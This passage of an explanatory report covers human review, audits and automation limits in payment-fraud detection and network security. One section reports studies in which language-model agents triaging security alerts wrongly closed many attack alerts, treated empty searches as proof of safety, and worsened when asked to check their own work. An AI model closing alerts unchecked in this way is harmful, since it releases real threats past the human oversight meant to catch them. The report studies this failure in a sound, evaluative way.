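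The reviews had some value. If fraudulent and honest purchases were the same size on average, the analysts' decisions lost roughly 9% of revenue, not counting their pay. Approving everything in that range would have lost about 13%, and refusing everything about 20%. Still, the analysts let through about half of the frauds at best. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model and the analysts were picking up the same signals from the same data, which would have given the analysts little basis for correcting the model.

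### Staff who caught wrong scores

The best evidence that people can correct a model in real work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the family's future risk. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more, the software marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

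A technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, often zeros, so staff sometimes saw a wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with the correct ones, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

Staff used the tool but did not follow it blindly. The share of the highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after they began using it. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They chose well, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest.

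Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake, a modest difference.

The staff could correct a wrong score without noticing that it was wrong. They had heard the phone call, which was not available to the model, and they could open the original records, where the data were still right. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. The study is retrospective and observational, so it can't separate these causes. Most of the errors were also small. A new kind of scam that a fraud model misses is a harder problem, because the model's inputs are correct and an analyst who reads only those inputs may miss the scam too.

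### Green's case against relying on oversight

A much more pessimistic view comes from Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 laws and policy documents that restrict fully automated decisions, protect human discretion or ask for "meaningful" human input. His argument runs as follows:

1. Most research finds that people oversee algorithms badly. They follow wrong advice and override good advice, explanations can make them trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.
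2. The task itself is close to impossible. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask those same staff to check its predictions.
3. A rule that requires a human reviewer therefore reassures the public without protecting it, and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system.
4. When the system fails, the blame falls on the reviewer instead of the people who chose the system. After a false facial-recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed the investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

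Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to show by experiment that its staff can oversee the tool. The agency would then have to publish the evidence, win public approval and keep monitoring how staff use it. Green doesn't conclude that agencies should remove human oversight.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the criticism seriously but describe the evidence as mixed, since operators did spot a system's errors in some studies. They name four things a person needs to reduce a risk: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions (including the ability to stay attentive), and the intention to do the job. On this view, a failed review may mean that the employer failed to ensure one of the four, and doesn't necessarily mean that people can't do the job.

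The Allegheny study also counts against Green's argument. He mentions it, but contrasts it with a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgments worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that dermatologists also became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

For fraud, Green's second step depends on what the reviewer can find out. Many of his examples concern judges who must guess what a defendant will do. Whether a transaction was fraudulent is usually a fact that can be discovered, and an analyst who phones the customer may discover it even if the model predicts better from the data. An analyst who spends a minute rereading the model's inputs is in the position Green describes, and the two experiments with the retailer's analysts are closer to that case. His points about reassurance and blame also apply to banks, since a bank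 can promise a human review of every alert without saying how many of the model's errors its reviewers catch.

### What makes a review independent

A review is independent to the extent that the analyst has good grounds for disagreeing with the model's answer. Researchers have tested some of the conditions for independence much more than others.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Information that the model lacked | In Allegheny County, staff with fuller information corrected many low scores, but this was not a controlled test |
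| Contact with the customer | Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that senior analysts, who may contact the customer, are always right, and did not test it |
| Enough time | Studies outside fraud link time pressure to automation bias |
| Authority to overrule | Allegheny staff skipped about a third of "mandatory" investigations despite needing approval |
| A hidden score | One fraud experiment found better accuracy without the score and the next found worse |
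| Known test cases in the queue | Neither fraud experiment tried this |

Analysts with formal authority to overrule a model might still hesitate to do so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overruling a system should not hurt a person's career, for example through a target for the number of cases handled. If a bank counts cases per hour, an analyst who stops to phone a customer looks less productive than one who agrees with the score. Green lists requiring a supervisor's approval among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

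In the second experiment, analysts who couldn't see the score took longer and refused 19% of honest purchases, compared with 12% when they could see it. Rather than hide the score in every case, a bank could therefore hide it in a random sample and compare the results with ordinary reviews. If analysts catch frauds in the sample that they miss when they can see a low score, automation bias is the likely reason. Alternatively, the bank could have analysts record a first opinion before they see the score, which Green cites as helpful in studies outside fraud.

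An analyst who can't see the model's score still has a hint that a payment is suspicious, because she receives only payments the model flagged. The bank can remove this hint by mixing in some payments that the model scored as low risk.

Seeding the queue with known frauds measures how many frauds the analysts miss, which can't be learned from ordinary records. If analysts catch about 60% of the seeded frauds, the margin of error on their true catch rate is about 14 percentage points with 50 test cases and about seven with 200. The test cases have to be rare and realistic. The 2021 experiment shows how much results can depend on the share of frauds analysts see, and analysts who know that tests are common may watch more closely than usual. Known frauds also come mostly from victims' reports, so a high score on the tests is weak evidence that analysts catch scams nobody reports. *Data Governance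 for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using cases with known errors to train reviewers as well.

### Language-model agents that help the analyst

Since 2025, developers have been building agents on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to take over parts of an investigation. An agent can search records, read the results, choose what to search for next and write a conclusion. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes triage in anti-money-laundering work as deciding whether an alert has an innocent explanation, needs further monitoring or should become a full case, using the customer's behaviour and background as well as the transactions.

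In the ThreatMark survey covered by Help Net Security, 91% of institutions agreed that AI can significantly shorten fraud investigations. ThreatMark is a vendor, and its survey recorded opinions without measuring how long investigations took.

The Singapore bank OCBC has published results from live use of a system that looks for money mules (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Detection, Attribution, Narration*). A conventional machine-learning model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate about 100. A language model then writes a short summary of the red flags in each case, using only the ten features that most affected the score. An analyst reviews every flagged customer before the bank acts.

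Analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old rules, while alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. Confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month. But the bank changed the detection model and added the written accounts at the same time, so the figures don't separate their effects. The evidence for the accounts is that analysts said they made the work easier, which may be unreliable because the retailer's analysts also felt surer with explanations that did not help.

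The 89% may also be somewhat too high. A customer counts as a mule if the analyst says so, and she decides after reading a fluent explanation of why the customer looks suspicious. If the explanation sways her, automation bias raises the system's measured success. Her verdict then goes back into the training data, so the next version of the model can learn to repeat the mistake. OCBC could check for this by withholding the explanation from a random sample of alerts.

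### Agents that close alerts

An agent that closes alerts itself needs a different kind of test, because no analyst may ever see its mistakes. Early results came from small sets of security alerts. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, recognised all 50 real threats and 46 of 50 false alarms. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, recognised only 32 of the 50 false alarms. A model that catches all 50 threats could still have a true miss rate of up to about 6%, and threats make up far less than half of a real queue.

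In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity on a company network, including an attack. For each of 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack, an agent had to search the records and then either close the alert or pass it to an analyst. The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent, all using the same language model. Every one wrongly closed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst closed 70%.

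The agents' search records show why. When a search found nothing, four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as if finding nothing meant there was no attack. They also gathered no stronger evidence before closing an alert than before passing it on, although closing it ended the investigation. Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. The agents mostly reinterpreted the evidence they already had instead of looking for more.

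The researchers' own design, AIDA, uses three agents. One proposes a decision, another challenges it without sharing the first one's reasoning, and the third decides between them and requires stronger evidence to close an alert. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches.

The 3.1% figure is less impressive than it looks. Two detection rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Forwarding every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. A security team might not know this in advance, but the test included only five alerts from attacks that resemble ordinary traffic, too few to show how AIDA handles them. The alerts also overlap heavily, so closing 40% of them does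 not mean missing 40% of attacks. The observations about how agents go wrong are more convincing than the ranking.

An organisation that adds such an agent may still say that it flags suspicious events for human review, but some of those events now get an automatic decision after they are flagged. If the payment is on hold, closing the alert releases it, which is an automatic approval. If the payment has already gone out, closing the alert gives up the chance to recover the money.

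Suppose an agent screens the 1,050 Pix alerts before any analyst sees them. It closes 90% of the false alerts but also 40% of the real frauds, as the best of the five standard approaches did with attack alerts.

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that reach analysts | 1,050 | 130 |
| Frauds among them | 50 | 30 |
| Precision of the queue | 5% | 23% |
| Share of all fraud that reaches an analyst | 90% | 54% |

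The analysts would notice a shorter queue with far fewer false alarms. Of the 920 alerts the agent closed, 900, or 98%, were for legitimate payments. That record would look excellent, but closing all 1,050 alerts unread would have been right 95% of the time.

The thresholds from the cost model also apply to the agent's decisions. In the running example, review costs less than approval when the chance of fraud is above 1.5%. Of the 920 alerts the agent closes, 2.2% are fraud, so it would be cheaper to send them all to the analysts, if the analysts had time. Closing them would be cheaper only if the agent missed at most 13 of the 50 frauds.

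Victims will later report some of the frauds that the agent released. In network security, a missed intrusion may go unreported, and Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert may get no further review. People have to reopen a random sample of closed alerts to find the errors. In this example, only about 2% would be frauds, so a bank would need to reopen many hundreds to tell a good agent from a poor one.

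## Evidence needed before a model may act alone

A bank also needs random checks on its main fraud model before letting it approve or block payments alone. Developers usually test a model on past payments whose outcomes they think they know. A high score on such a test is a good reason to keep studying the model, but the bank can't use it to predict how often the model's automatic actions will be wrong next month.

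### Why test scores can be too high

Some high scores come from leakage, which means that the model learned from information it would not have when making a real decision. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026) deliberately caused leakage to measure its effect. It added artificial frauds to balance a card-fraud dataset before separating the training data from the test data, so traces of the test cases could reach the model. Average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards a model for putting frauds at the top of its list, rose by more than 0.15. Many published studies prepare their data in this wrong order, according to *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025), a review of card-fraud research. Most also fail to test the model on payments made later than the ones it learned from.

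That second omission can hide a large drop in performance. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), a model's AUC fell from 0.977 in validation to 0.853 on later transactions, and its average precision fell from 0.925 to 0.537. The drop in average precision matters more because a bank acts mainly on the highest scores.

A correctly run test can also mislead if its labels are wrong. *Argo-Bench* (2026) describes a simulated company that wants to find couriers who steal orders. GPT-6 Astra, an AI model from OpenAI, built a classifier that reached an AUC of 0.932 against the company's past decisions. But those decisions were reliable only when the company had deactivated the courier. Its risk engine had deactivated 203 of the 659 couriers it warned in the first half of the year, and 199 of those 203 were thieves. Of the 456 it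 left active, 254 were also thieves. A classifier that copied the engine perfectly would therefore miss 56% of the thieves among the warned couriers. The instructions had recommended these labels, so the result isn't evidence that Astra chooses labels badly. A real company would not have the simulator's list of thieves and might never notice the problem.

### Late and missing labels

Fraud labels take time to arrive. On one real card system, the issuer blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, according to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. Stripe allows more time for customers to dispute payments. Manapat (2018), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, describes training a model on payments from January to September, testing it on October's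 and launching it on 31 December, when the newest test data were two months old.

The labels also depend on which payments the previous model flagged. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied more than 75 million online card payments, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day, all from those the model ranked riskiest. Other payments get their labels later. If the cardholder hasn't disputed a payment after a set period, the bank assumes it was genuine.

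Reviewers give no verdict on a fraud that the model ranks low. If the cardholder also misses it, it enters the training data as a genuine payment, and the next model learns to treat similar frauds as safe. The scale of this problem is hard to measure on real data. In the simulated money-laundering data of *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), where every criminal payment is known, only 14.5% of the 2,995 criminal payments had a label.

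Dal Pozzolo and colleagues got the most precise alerts by training one classifier on investigators' verdicts and another on the delayed labels, then averaging their scores, as in the card-fraud system described earlier. Training one classifier on all the labels worked less well because the few recent verdicts had little influence. The classifier trained only on verdicts was good at picking the riskiest cards but worst of all at ranking payments in general. A bank that learns mainly from investigated alerts may therefore have a model that finds fraud well but gives poor evidence about which payments are safe to approve.

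Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to the kinds of cases it under-represents. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on investigators' verdicts, and the alerts became less precise. Investigators see the riskiest payments most often, so the correction gave the least weight to the payments most likely to be fraudulent. The same method worked when the researchers chose labelled payments at random from those above €500, so that eligibility for the sample depended only on the amount.

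*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions under which selective labels can give a single figure for a model's performance instead of a range. Every kind of case must have some chance of being observed, and among cases with the same recorded features, the choice of which to observe must be unrelated to the outcome. Choosing cases at random satisfies both conditions. A bank that blocks everything above a threshold breaks the first, and an analyst who decides after a phone call may break the second, because the call isn't in the recorded features.

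Insurers face a similar problem when they investigate only the most suspicious claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends choosing each claim with a probability proportional to its predicted chance of fraud, so that investigators also see some less suspicious claims. However, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests to check payments chosen only for the information they would provide, since each check would displace a riskier case. Managers who want random checks therefore have to reserve time for them.

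### Letting a few blocked payments through

Manapat explains how blocking fraud can make the next model worse. A year after the first model, his team trained another with the same method, features and amount of data, and it performed much worse. He attributes most of the decline to the first model having blocked the frauds that the second needed as training examples, rather than to fraudsters adapting. According to the abstract of another Stripe talk, published by PyData, new models trained this way would "forget" how to detect fraud.

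As a remedy, he describes letting through a random 5% of the payments the model would block and waiting to see whether they are fraudulent. Each released payment then represents 20 that the model would have blocked. His made-up example has a million payments and a rule that blocks payments scoring above 50.

| | Payments | Outcomes observed | Frauds observed | Weight | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
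| Score below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Score above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

Four-fifths of the released payments were frauds, so the rule's precision is about 80%. The rule catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Without the weights, it would seem to catch only 4,000 of 14,000, or 29%. The bank uses the same weights to train the next model.

Releasing all the payments the model would block at the same rate is wasteful, because the bank learns little from those that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat prefers a release rate that falls as the score rises. Each released payment's weight is then one divided by its chance of release, so a payment with a one-in-five chance counts as five. The bank can use the same data to estimate how any number of other thresholds or models would have performed.

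Very small chances of release make the estimates unstable, however. If one in 10,000 of the top-scoring payments goes through, that payment counts as 10,000. Stripe's estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window. Fraudsters can also make repeated attempts. A fraudster who tries a card ten times, with an independent 5% chance of release each time, has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. The attempts are also related, which makes the estimates unreliable. Manapat's solution is to make one random choice for the whole checkout session.

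In the running example, if the bank releases a $500 payment with a 30% chance of fraud, it loses $150 on average but avoids $28 in harm from wrongful blocks, a net cost of $122. At a 90% chance, the net cost is $446. Manapat imagines a risk team that deliberately lets through $10,000 of fraud a month, which would pay for about 82 releases at a 30% chance of fraud or 22 at 90%.

The ethical objection is that the company knowingly lets a probable crime go ahead, and someone who never agreed to the experiment may bear the loss. On Stripe, that is often the merchant. On Pix, it could be a customer who loses her savings with little chance of recovering them. The company can reply that wrongful blocks also harm people who never agreed to them, and that it can't reduce those blocks without measuring them. This is a fair defence of releasing small card payments if the company covers the losses, but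 a poor one for releasing a large transfer that looks like a scam, especially since the bank could hold the transfer and phone the customer instead. Such a call is a diagnostic audit, a human check of a randomly chosen event that the system would otherwise have handled alone. It doesn't deliberately expose anyone to a loss, but its accuracy depends on the investigator.

### When fraud changes

Even an accurate measurement goes out of date, because fraud and customers' habits change over time (drift). Suppose a calibrated model gives a payment a 10% chance of fraud. If fraud then triples and nothing else changes, the odds of fraud on that payment rise from 1:9 to 1:3, so its true chance of fraud is 25%. In the running example, the bank should now block the payment, but the system still sends it for review. The model's AUC doesn't change, because every payment keeps its place in the ranking.

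*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives an example of this kind of shift, in which accuracy falls modestly while the average gap between predicted and actual rates grows from 0.01 to 0.15. It also cites research in which 50 new labelled examples restored most of the lost calibration. A bank would probably need far more, because if 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a random sample of 50 has a 90% chance of containing no fraud.

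Fraudsters adapt to detection, and outside events can change fraud suddenly. According to *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026), patterns that once identified fraud in Bitcoin transactions can stop working after a shutdown or a policy change. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues simulated sudden changes by joining card payments from non-consecutive months. Precision among the checked cards fell by 12.5% for a classifier trained only on delayed labels and by 7.7% for the version that also used recent verdicts.

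### Deng's rule for permitting automation

Deng proposes a procedure for deciding whether the evidence is good enough to let a model act. The bank first sets his two limits on errors, for example 2% fraud among automatically approved payments and 5% legitimate payments among blocked ones. In each period, it then does the following:

1. It chooses events at random for audit, with the same probability for each.
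2. It uses only the audit results that have arrived by then.
3. For each threshold it is considering, it counts the audits and errors and works out the average age of the evidence.
4. It calculates an upper bound on the past error rate and adds an allowance for how much the rate may have risen since. If the sum exceeds the limit, the model may not act alone at that threshold.
5. From the thresholds that pass, it picks the ones that automate the most events.
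6. If the approval and blocking ranges overlap, it keeps automatic approval and turns off automatic blocking.
7. It sends everything else to people and counts the audits as part of their workload.

Deng works through one day of online purchases. Among 6,643 audited purchases that the model would have approved, 85 were fraudulent, a rate of 1.28%. The upper bound on that rate, with no allowance for change, was 1.906%. This was below the 2% limit, so the system could approve 2,777 purchases by itself. People decided another 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, so they reviewed 24.4% of the day's purchases. The true error rate among the approved purchases was 1.48%.

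The system only narrowly accepted that threshold, though. The evidence was 15 days old on average, so if the bank had assumed the error rate could rise by even 0.01 percentage points a day, the sum would have been 2.06% and the system would have rejected the threshold.

### Why past data alone can't settle it

The allowance is an assumption, and Deng proves that a bank needs one. The proof compares two worlds in which the bank has seen exactly the same scores, audits and fraud reports up to now. In the first, every payment the system handles automatically today is handled correctly, while in the second, every one is an error. Because the bank has the same information in both, any rule it follows must make the same decision in both. If the rule permits automation, its guarantee is false in the second world. So no rule can guarantee today's error rate from past data unless the bank also assumes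 something about how fast the rate can change.

The second world is absurdly pessimistic. The proof shows only that the assumption has to come from something other than past evidence, which can still be useful. Watching the scores is not enough either, since fraudsters can change their methods while the scores look the same. Deng wants the bank to choose the allowance before it sees the audit errors, so that nobody can adjust the allowance to get the answer they want.

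### How many audits a bank needs

The smallest useful sample is one in which the auditors find no errors. If the true error rate equals the limit, the chance that *n* audits are all clean is (1 − limit)ⁿ. The bank needs this chance to be 5% or less, so

*n* = log(0.05) / log(1 − limit), rounded up

| Limit on errors | Left after the allowance for staleness | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 149 |
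| 2% | 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 5,990 |

Spending half the limit on staleness roughly doubles the sample. If the allowance uses up the whole limit, no number of audits is enough.

These are minimum figures. If the auditors find one error, the figure in the first row rises from 149 to 236. Testing many thresholds also raises the figures, because a bank that tries 40 has 40 chances of finding one that looks safe by luck. Deng's correction for 40 thresholds, two actions and repeated testing raises the first-row figure to 390 in the first period and 846 by the hundredth.

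The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every fraud. If they recognise only 60%, a true error rate of 2% looks like 1.2%, and the minimum in the first row rises to 249 even without the other corrections. The retailer's analysts described in the previous section caught about half of frauds at best, so a quick review of the data on screen would be a weak audit.

### What Deng's tests found

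Deng tested the procedure on online purchases, European card payments and Bitcoin transactions, each in time order. The limit on fraud among approved events was 2% for the purchases and Bitcoin and 0.1% for the card payments. Under his initial assumption that error rates would not rise, the system automatically handled an average of 84.4% of the purchases, 67.4% of the card payments and 81.3% of the Bitcoin transactions. People reviewed 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1% respectively, including audits.

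More auditing first reduced the human workload and then increased it. In separate runs on the online purchases, people reviewed 27.0% of events at a 5% audit rate, 23.2% at 10%, 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%. The bank needs audits to gather enough evidence to automate much, but too many audits take up the time that automation was meant to save.

Slow labels also reduced automation. For the Bitcoin transactions, at a 20% audit rate, automation fell from 75.3% with immediate labels to 42.4% when labels took seven periods to arrive.

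The allowance for change had the largest effect. The table gives the share of events automated when the bank assumes the error rate can rise by a given fraction of the limit each period. A period is a day for the purchases, an hour for the card payments and one of the dataset's time steps for Bitcoin, so the columns aren't comparable.

| Assumed rise per period, as a share of the limit | Online purchases | Card payments | Bitcoin |
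|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.5% | 71.1% | 56.5% | 77.9% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A manager who wants automation can therefore get it by assuming that fraud changes slowly. Deng simulated what happens when the system allows for too little change. With the correct allowance, the system wrongly permitted an unsafe action at most 4% of the time. With half that allowance, the rate reached 61% in the worst case, and with none it reached almost 100%. Too large an allowance was safe but made the system refuse most of the actions it should have permitted. Past data offered little help in choosing the allowance, because the earlier periods contained too few audits to estimate how fast error rates had been changing.

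Automatic blocking passed the test only on the Bitcoin data. The card data contain only 346 frauds after the training period, too few for blocking to have had much chance of passing. With a fifth of events audited, even a rule that blocked every fraud and nothing else would have produced about 70 audits, and Deng's correction requires at least 154 for a 5% limit. The purchase data included thousands of frauds, so blocking probably failed there because the model was not precise enough to isolate them.

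Allowing at most 5% of blocks to be wrong may be stricter than what companies apply in practice. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. If the fraud rate is measured before any blocking, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds and 1,000 wrongful blocks. Even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of its blocks would be wrong.

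A limit on the error rate can also allow more fraud than it seems to. About 1.4% of the automatically approved purchases were fraudulent, which is below the 2% limit, but the system approved so many purchases that these frauds made up roughly a third of all the fraud in the test. The limit also doesn't account for the amount of money involved. Among the card payments the system approved, the fraudulent share of the total value was about three times the fraudulent share of the number of payments.

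The averages also hide bad periods. On the Bitcoin data, the error rate exceeded its limit in about 20% of the periods in which the system automated an action. Some of these excesses are due to chance, because Deng's guarantee applies to the underlying risk and not to every batch. Others may have occurred because the assumption of no change was wrong. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* describes an abrupt change in the original version of these data.

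### The failed stress test and other limits

Deng also ran a test on a million synthetic bank account applications. Before the test, Deng predicted that the system would stop automating and send every application to people if the bank assumed that the error rate could rise by 10% of the limit each month. Under that assumption, the system still automated 99.2% of applications, and the prediction failed in all ten repetitions.

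The failure occurred because the evidence was only one month old, so the allowance used up just 10% of the limit, and the audits left far more room than that. The 2% limit was also easy to meet, because only 1.3% of the applications in the test period were fraudulent. A system that approved every application would have stayed below it. A bank should compare any limit with the base rate of fraud before treating it as a safeguard. Deng concludes that organisations cannot all use the same assumed rate of change as the signal to stop automating.

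The whole evaluation comes from one preprint by one author. Deng simulated both the label delays and the audits. The audits revealed labels already in the data, so the simulated auditors never made mistakes. The amount of automation also depended heavily on the model. With a simpler one, it fell from 84.4% to 35.6% on the online purchases and from 81.3% to 36.4% on the Bitcoin data. The proof and the sample sizes are sound regardless, but nobody knows how much automation the procedure would permit at a working bank.

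### From silent scoring to automatic blocks

A bank can gather the evidence in stages, starting with those in which a mistake by the model does the least harm.

| Stage | What the model does | What the bank can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Silent scoring | Scores payments without affecting them | Precision and calibration on current payments |
| Flags | Alerts an analyst while the payment goes ahead | How many alerts analysts can handle, and how often they are right |
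| Reversible holds | Pauses a payment until someone decides | How honest customers react, and how many holds expire |
| Automatic blocks | Refuses a payment alone | Only what audits, random releases and complaints reveal |

During silent scoring, the new model blocks no payments, so the bank can see how they turn out, except for any that an older system still blocks. This stage has to last longer than the delay in getting labels. On Pix, where customers have 80 days to contest a payment, a month of silent scoring takes almost four months to yield complete labels. When analysts review flagged and held payments, the bank should also give them a random sample of payments that the model scored as safe. Otherwise it will learn nothing about the frauds that the model misses.

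The bank should start automatic blocking with the highest scores and with payments that the customer can easily retry, then widen the range as audits accumulate. Audits or random releases have to continue as long as the blocking does, because blocking a payment does not show whether it was fraudulent.

The clearest reason to go back a stage is that the upper bound plus the allowance has risen above the limit. This can happen without any new errors, because the audits have stopped and the evidence is ageing. The model then loses its permission even if nobody has noticed a problem. A bank should also go back when it replaces the model, since the old audits measured a different one, or when a new product or payment rule changes who is paying whom. It should do the same if it removes a safeguard that was in place during testing, as the UK tax authority did in a benefits case described later.

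Statistical monitors can catch changes that nobody announced. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes a control chart that accumulates evidence that predicted probabilities no longer match outcomes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when calibration shifts and estimates when the shift began. It would not flag a model that was badly calibrated from the start, so a bank should check calibration before relying on this monitor. Both monitors need outcomes, so if labels take 60 days to arrive, the first evidence of a problem will also take 60 days.

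Verdicts on held payments and successful complaints about blocks arrive sooner, but they are harder to interpret. A sudden rise in blocks could mean that the model has started blocking honest customers or that it is stopping a real attack. The bank can find out which by holding a random sample of the payments the model would have blocked and having analysts investigate them the same day.

Going back a stage also creates work. In Deng's tests on card payments, people had to review 46% of events on average, but more than half in 41% of the periods. A team staffed for the average would have been overwhelmed, and on a system like Pix, many of the held payments would then have settled unreviewed. Before a bank permits automatic blocks, it should therefore decide which payments its analysts would review if the permission lapsed, and whether the rest would go through, face a step-up check or stay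 blocked.

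## Automatic containment in computer security

Companies that defend computer networks also have to decide when software may act alone. An intrusion detection system searches network traffic and activity logs for signs of a break-in and flags them to an analyst. An intrusion prevention system responds to the same signs by blocking the traffic. Newer products can also disable a user's account or isolate a machine from the network. These actions are called containment because they stop an attacker who is already inside from spreading.

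### Axelsson's argument about false alarms

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-positive rate limits a detector far more than the share of attacks it catches. He imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 records in a million belong to an attack. If ten records make up one event, the site has 100,000 events a day. The precision formula from the first section then gives these results:

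| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision if it catches every attack | Precision if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

In the last row, catching every attack instead of 70% raises precision by only nine percentage points. Cutting false positives from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 raises it by 46 to 50 points.

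Axelsson assumed that the site's only security officer would stop trusting the alarms if about half were false. He had no experiments on intrusion alarms to support this, so he relied on research in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators would lose trust at an even lower share of false alarms. The 50% limit is therefore much less well supported than the arithmetic.

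He also expected the problem to persist, because faster computers write more records without attracting proportionally more attacks. Later evidence supports him. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study in which analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, only 0.01% of them linked to real attacks.

One way around the problem is to judge groups of related events instead of single ones. Suppose software sorts the 100,000 daily events into 1,000 incidents, two of which are attacks. A detector that catches both and mistakes one harmless incident in 1,000 for an attack has a precision of 67%, compared with 2% for the same error rate on single events.

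### What analysts mean by a false alarm

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres (the teams that monitor alarms) and interviewed 21 people at seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. Eighteen said that detecting a threat and doing the initial analysis require a human in the loop, though analysts have an interest in that answer.

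The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. One survey participant reported finding one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another reported 50 legitimate alerts in every 200. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the 99% consisted mostly of what one interviewee called benign triggers, which are alarms that correctly detect what their rules describe, although the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, a rule may correctly report an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because an old program needs it. A false alarm in the narrower sense goes off when nothing relevant to security has happened.

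False alarms can do more harm when software acts on them. One analyst described a customer that sells a product called a drop table, apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. An analyst can dismiss that alarm, but a prevention system using the same rule could block the sale.

Local knowledge can prevent such mistakes, but even people on site may lack it. In another case, analysts investigated a flood of unusual traffic before learning that the network team sitting next to them had installed a new tool.

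According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most security operations centres avoid automated decisions that could disrupt business. Before the 2013 breach at Target, the retailer's security staff had switched off a feature that could have deleted the attackers' malware automatically. That decision hurt Target in the breach, but nobody knows how many harmless files it had kept from being deleted. Some teams also lack the authority to act. An analyst at an outside contractor said his company could notify customers but not shut down their connections.

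### How Microsoft Defender contains an attack

Microsoft's security product Defender XDR includes a feature called automatic attack disruption, which the company introduced in November 2022. Microsoft describes it in three steps:

1. Defender joins signals from devices, user accounts, email and online applications into one incident.
2. It identifies the accounts and devices that the attacker controls.
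3. It contains them while the attack is still in progress.

Several suspicious signals together are less likely to have an innocent explanation than one alone. A sign-in from a new country might be an employee on holiday, but it's more worrying if the same account then copies passwords from a server. Prinos and Brush cite an analysis of 16,400 detection results from 37 vendors, which concluded that alerts about single steps don't give these products enough confidence to act.

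| Action | What happens | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Contain user | Protected devices restrict the account's sign-ins and access to files | The account stays enabled in the company's directory |
| Disable user | Defender suspends the account itself | Other accounts |
| Contain device | Other protected devices refuse traffic to and from the machine | Connections that don't involve those devices |
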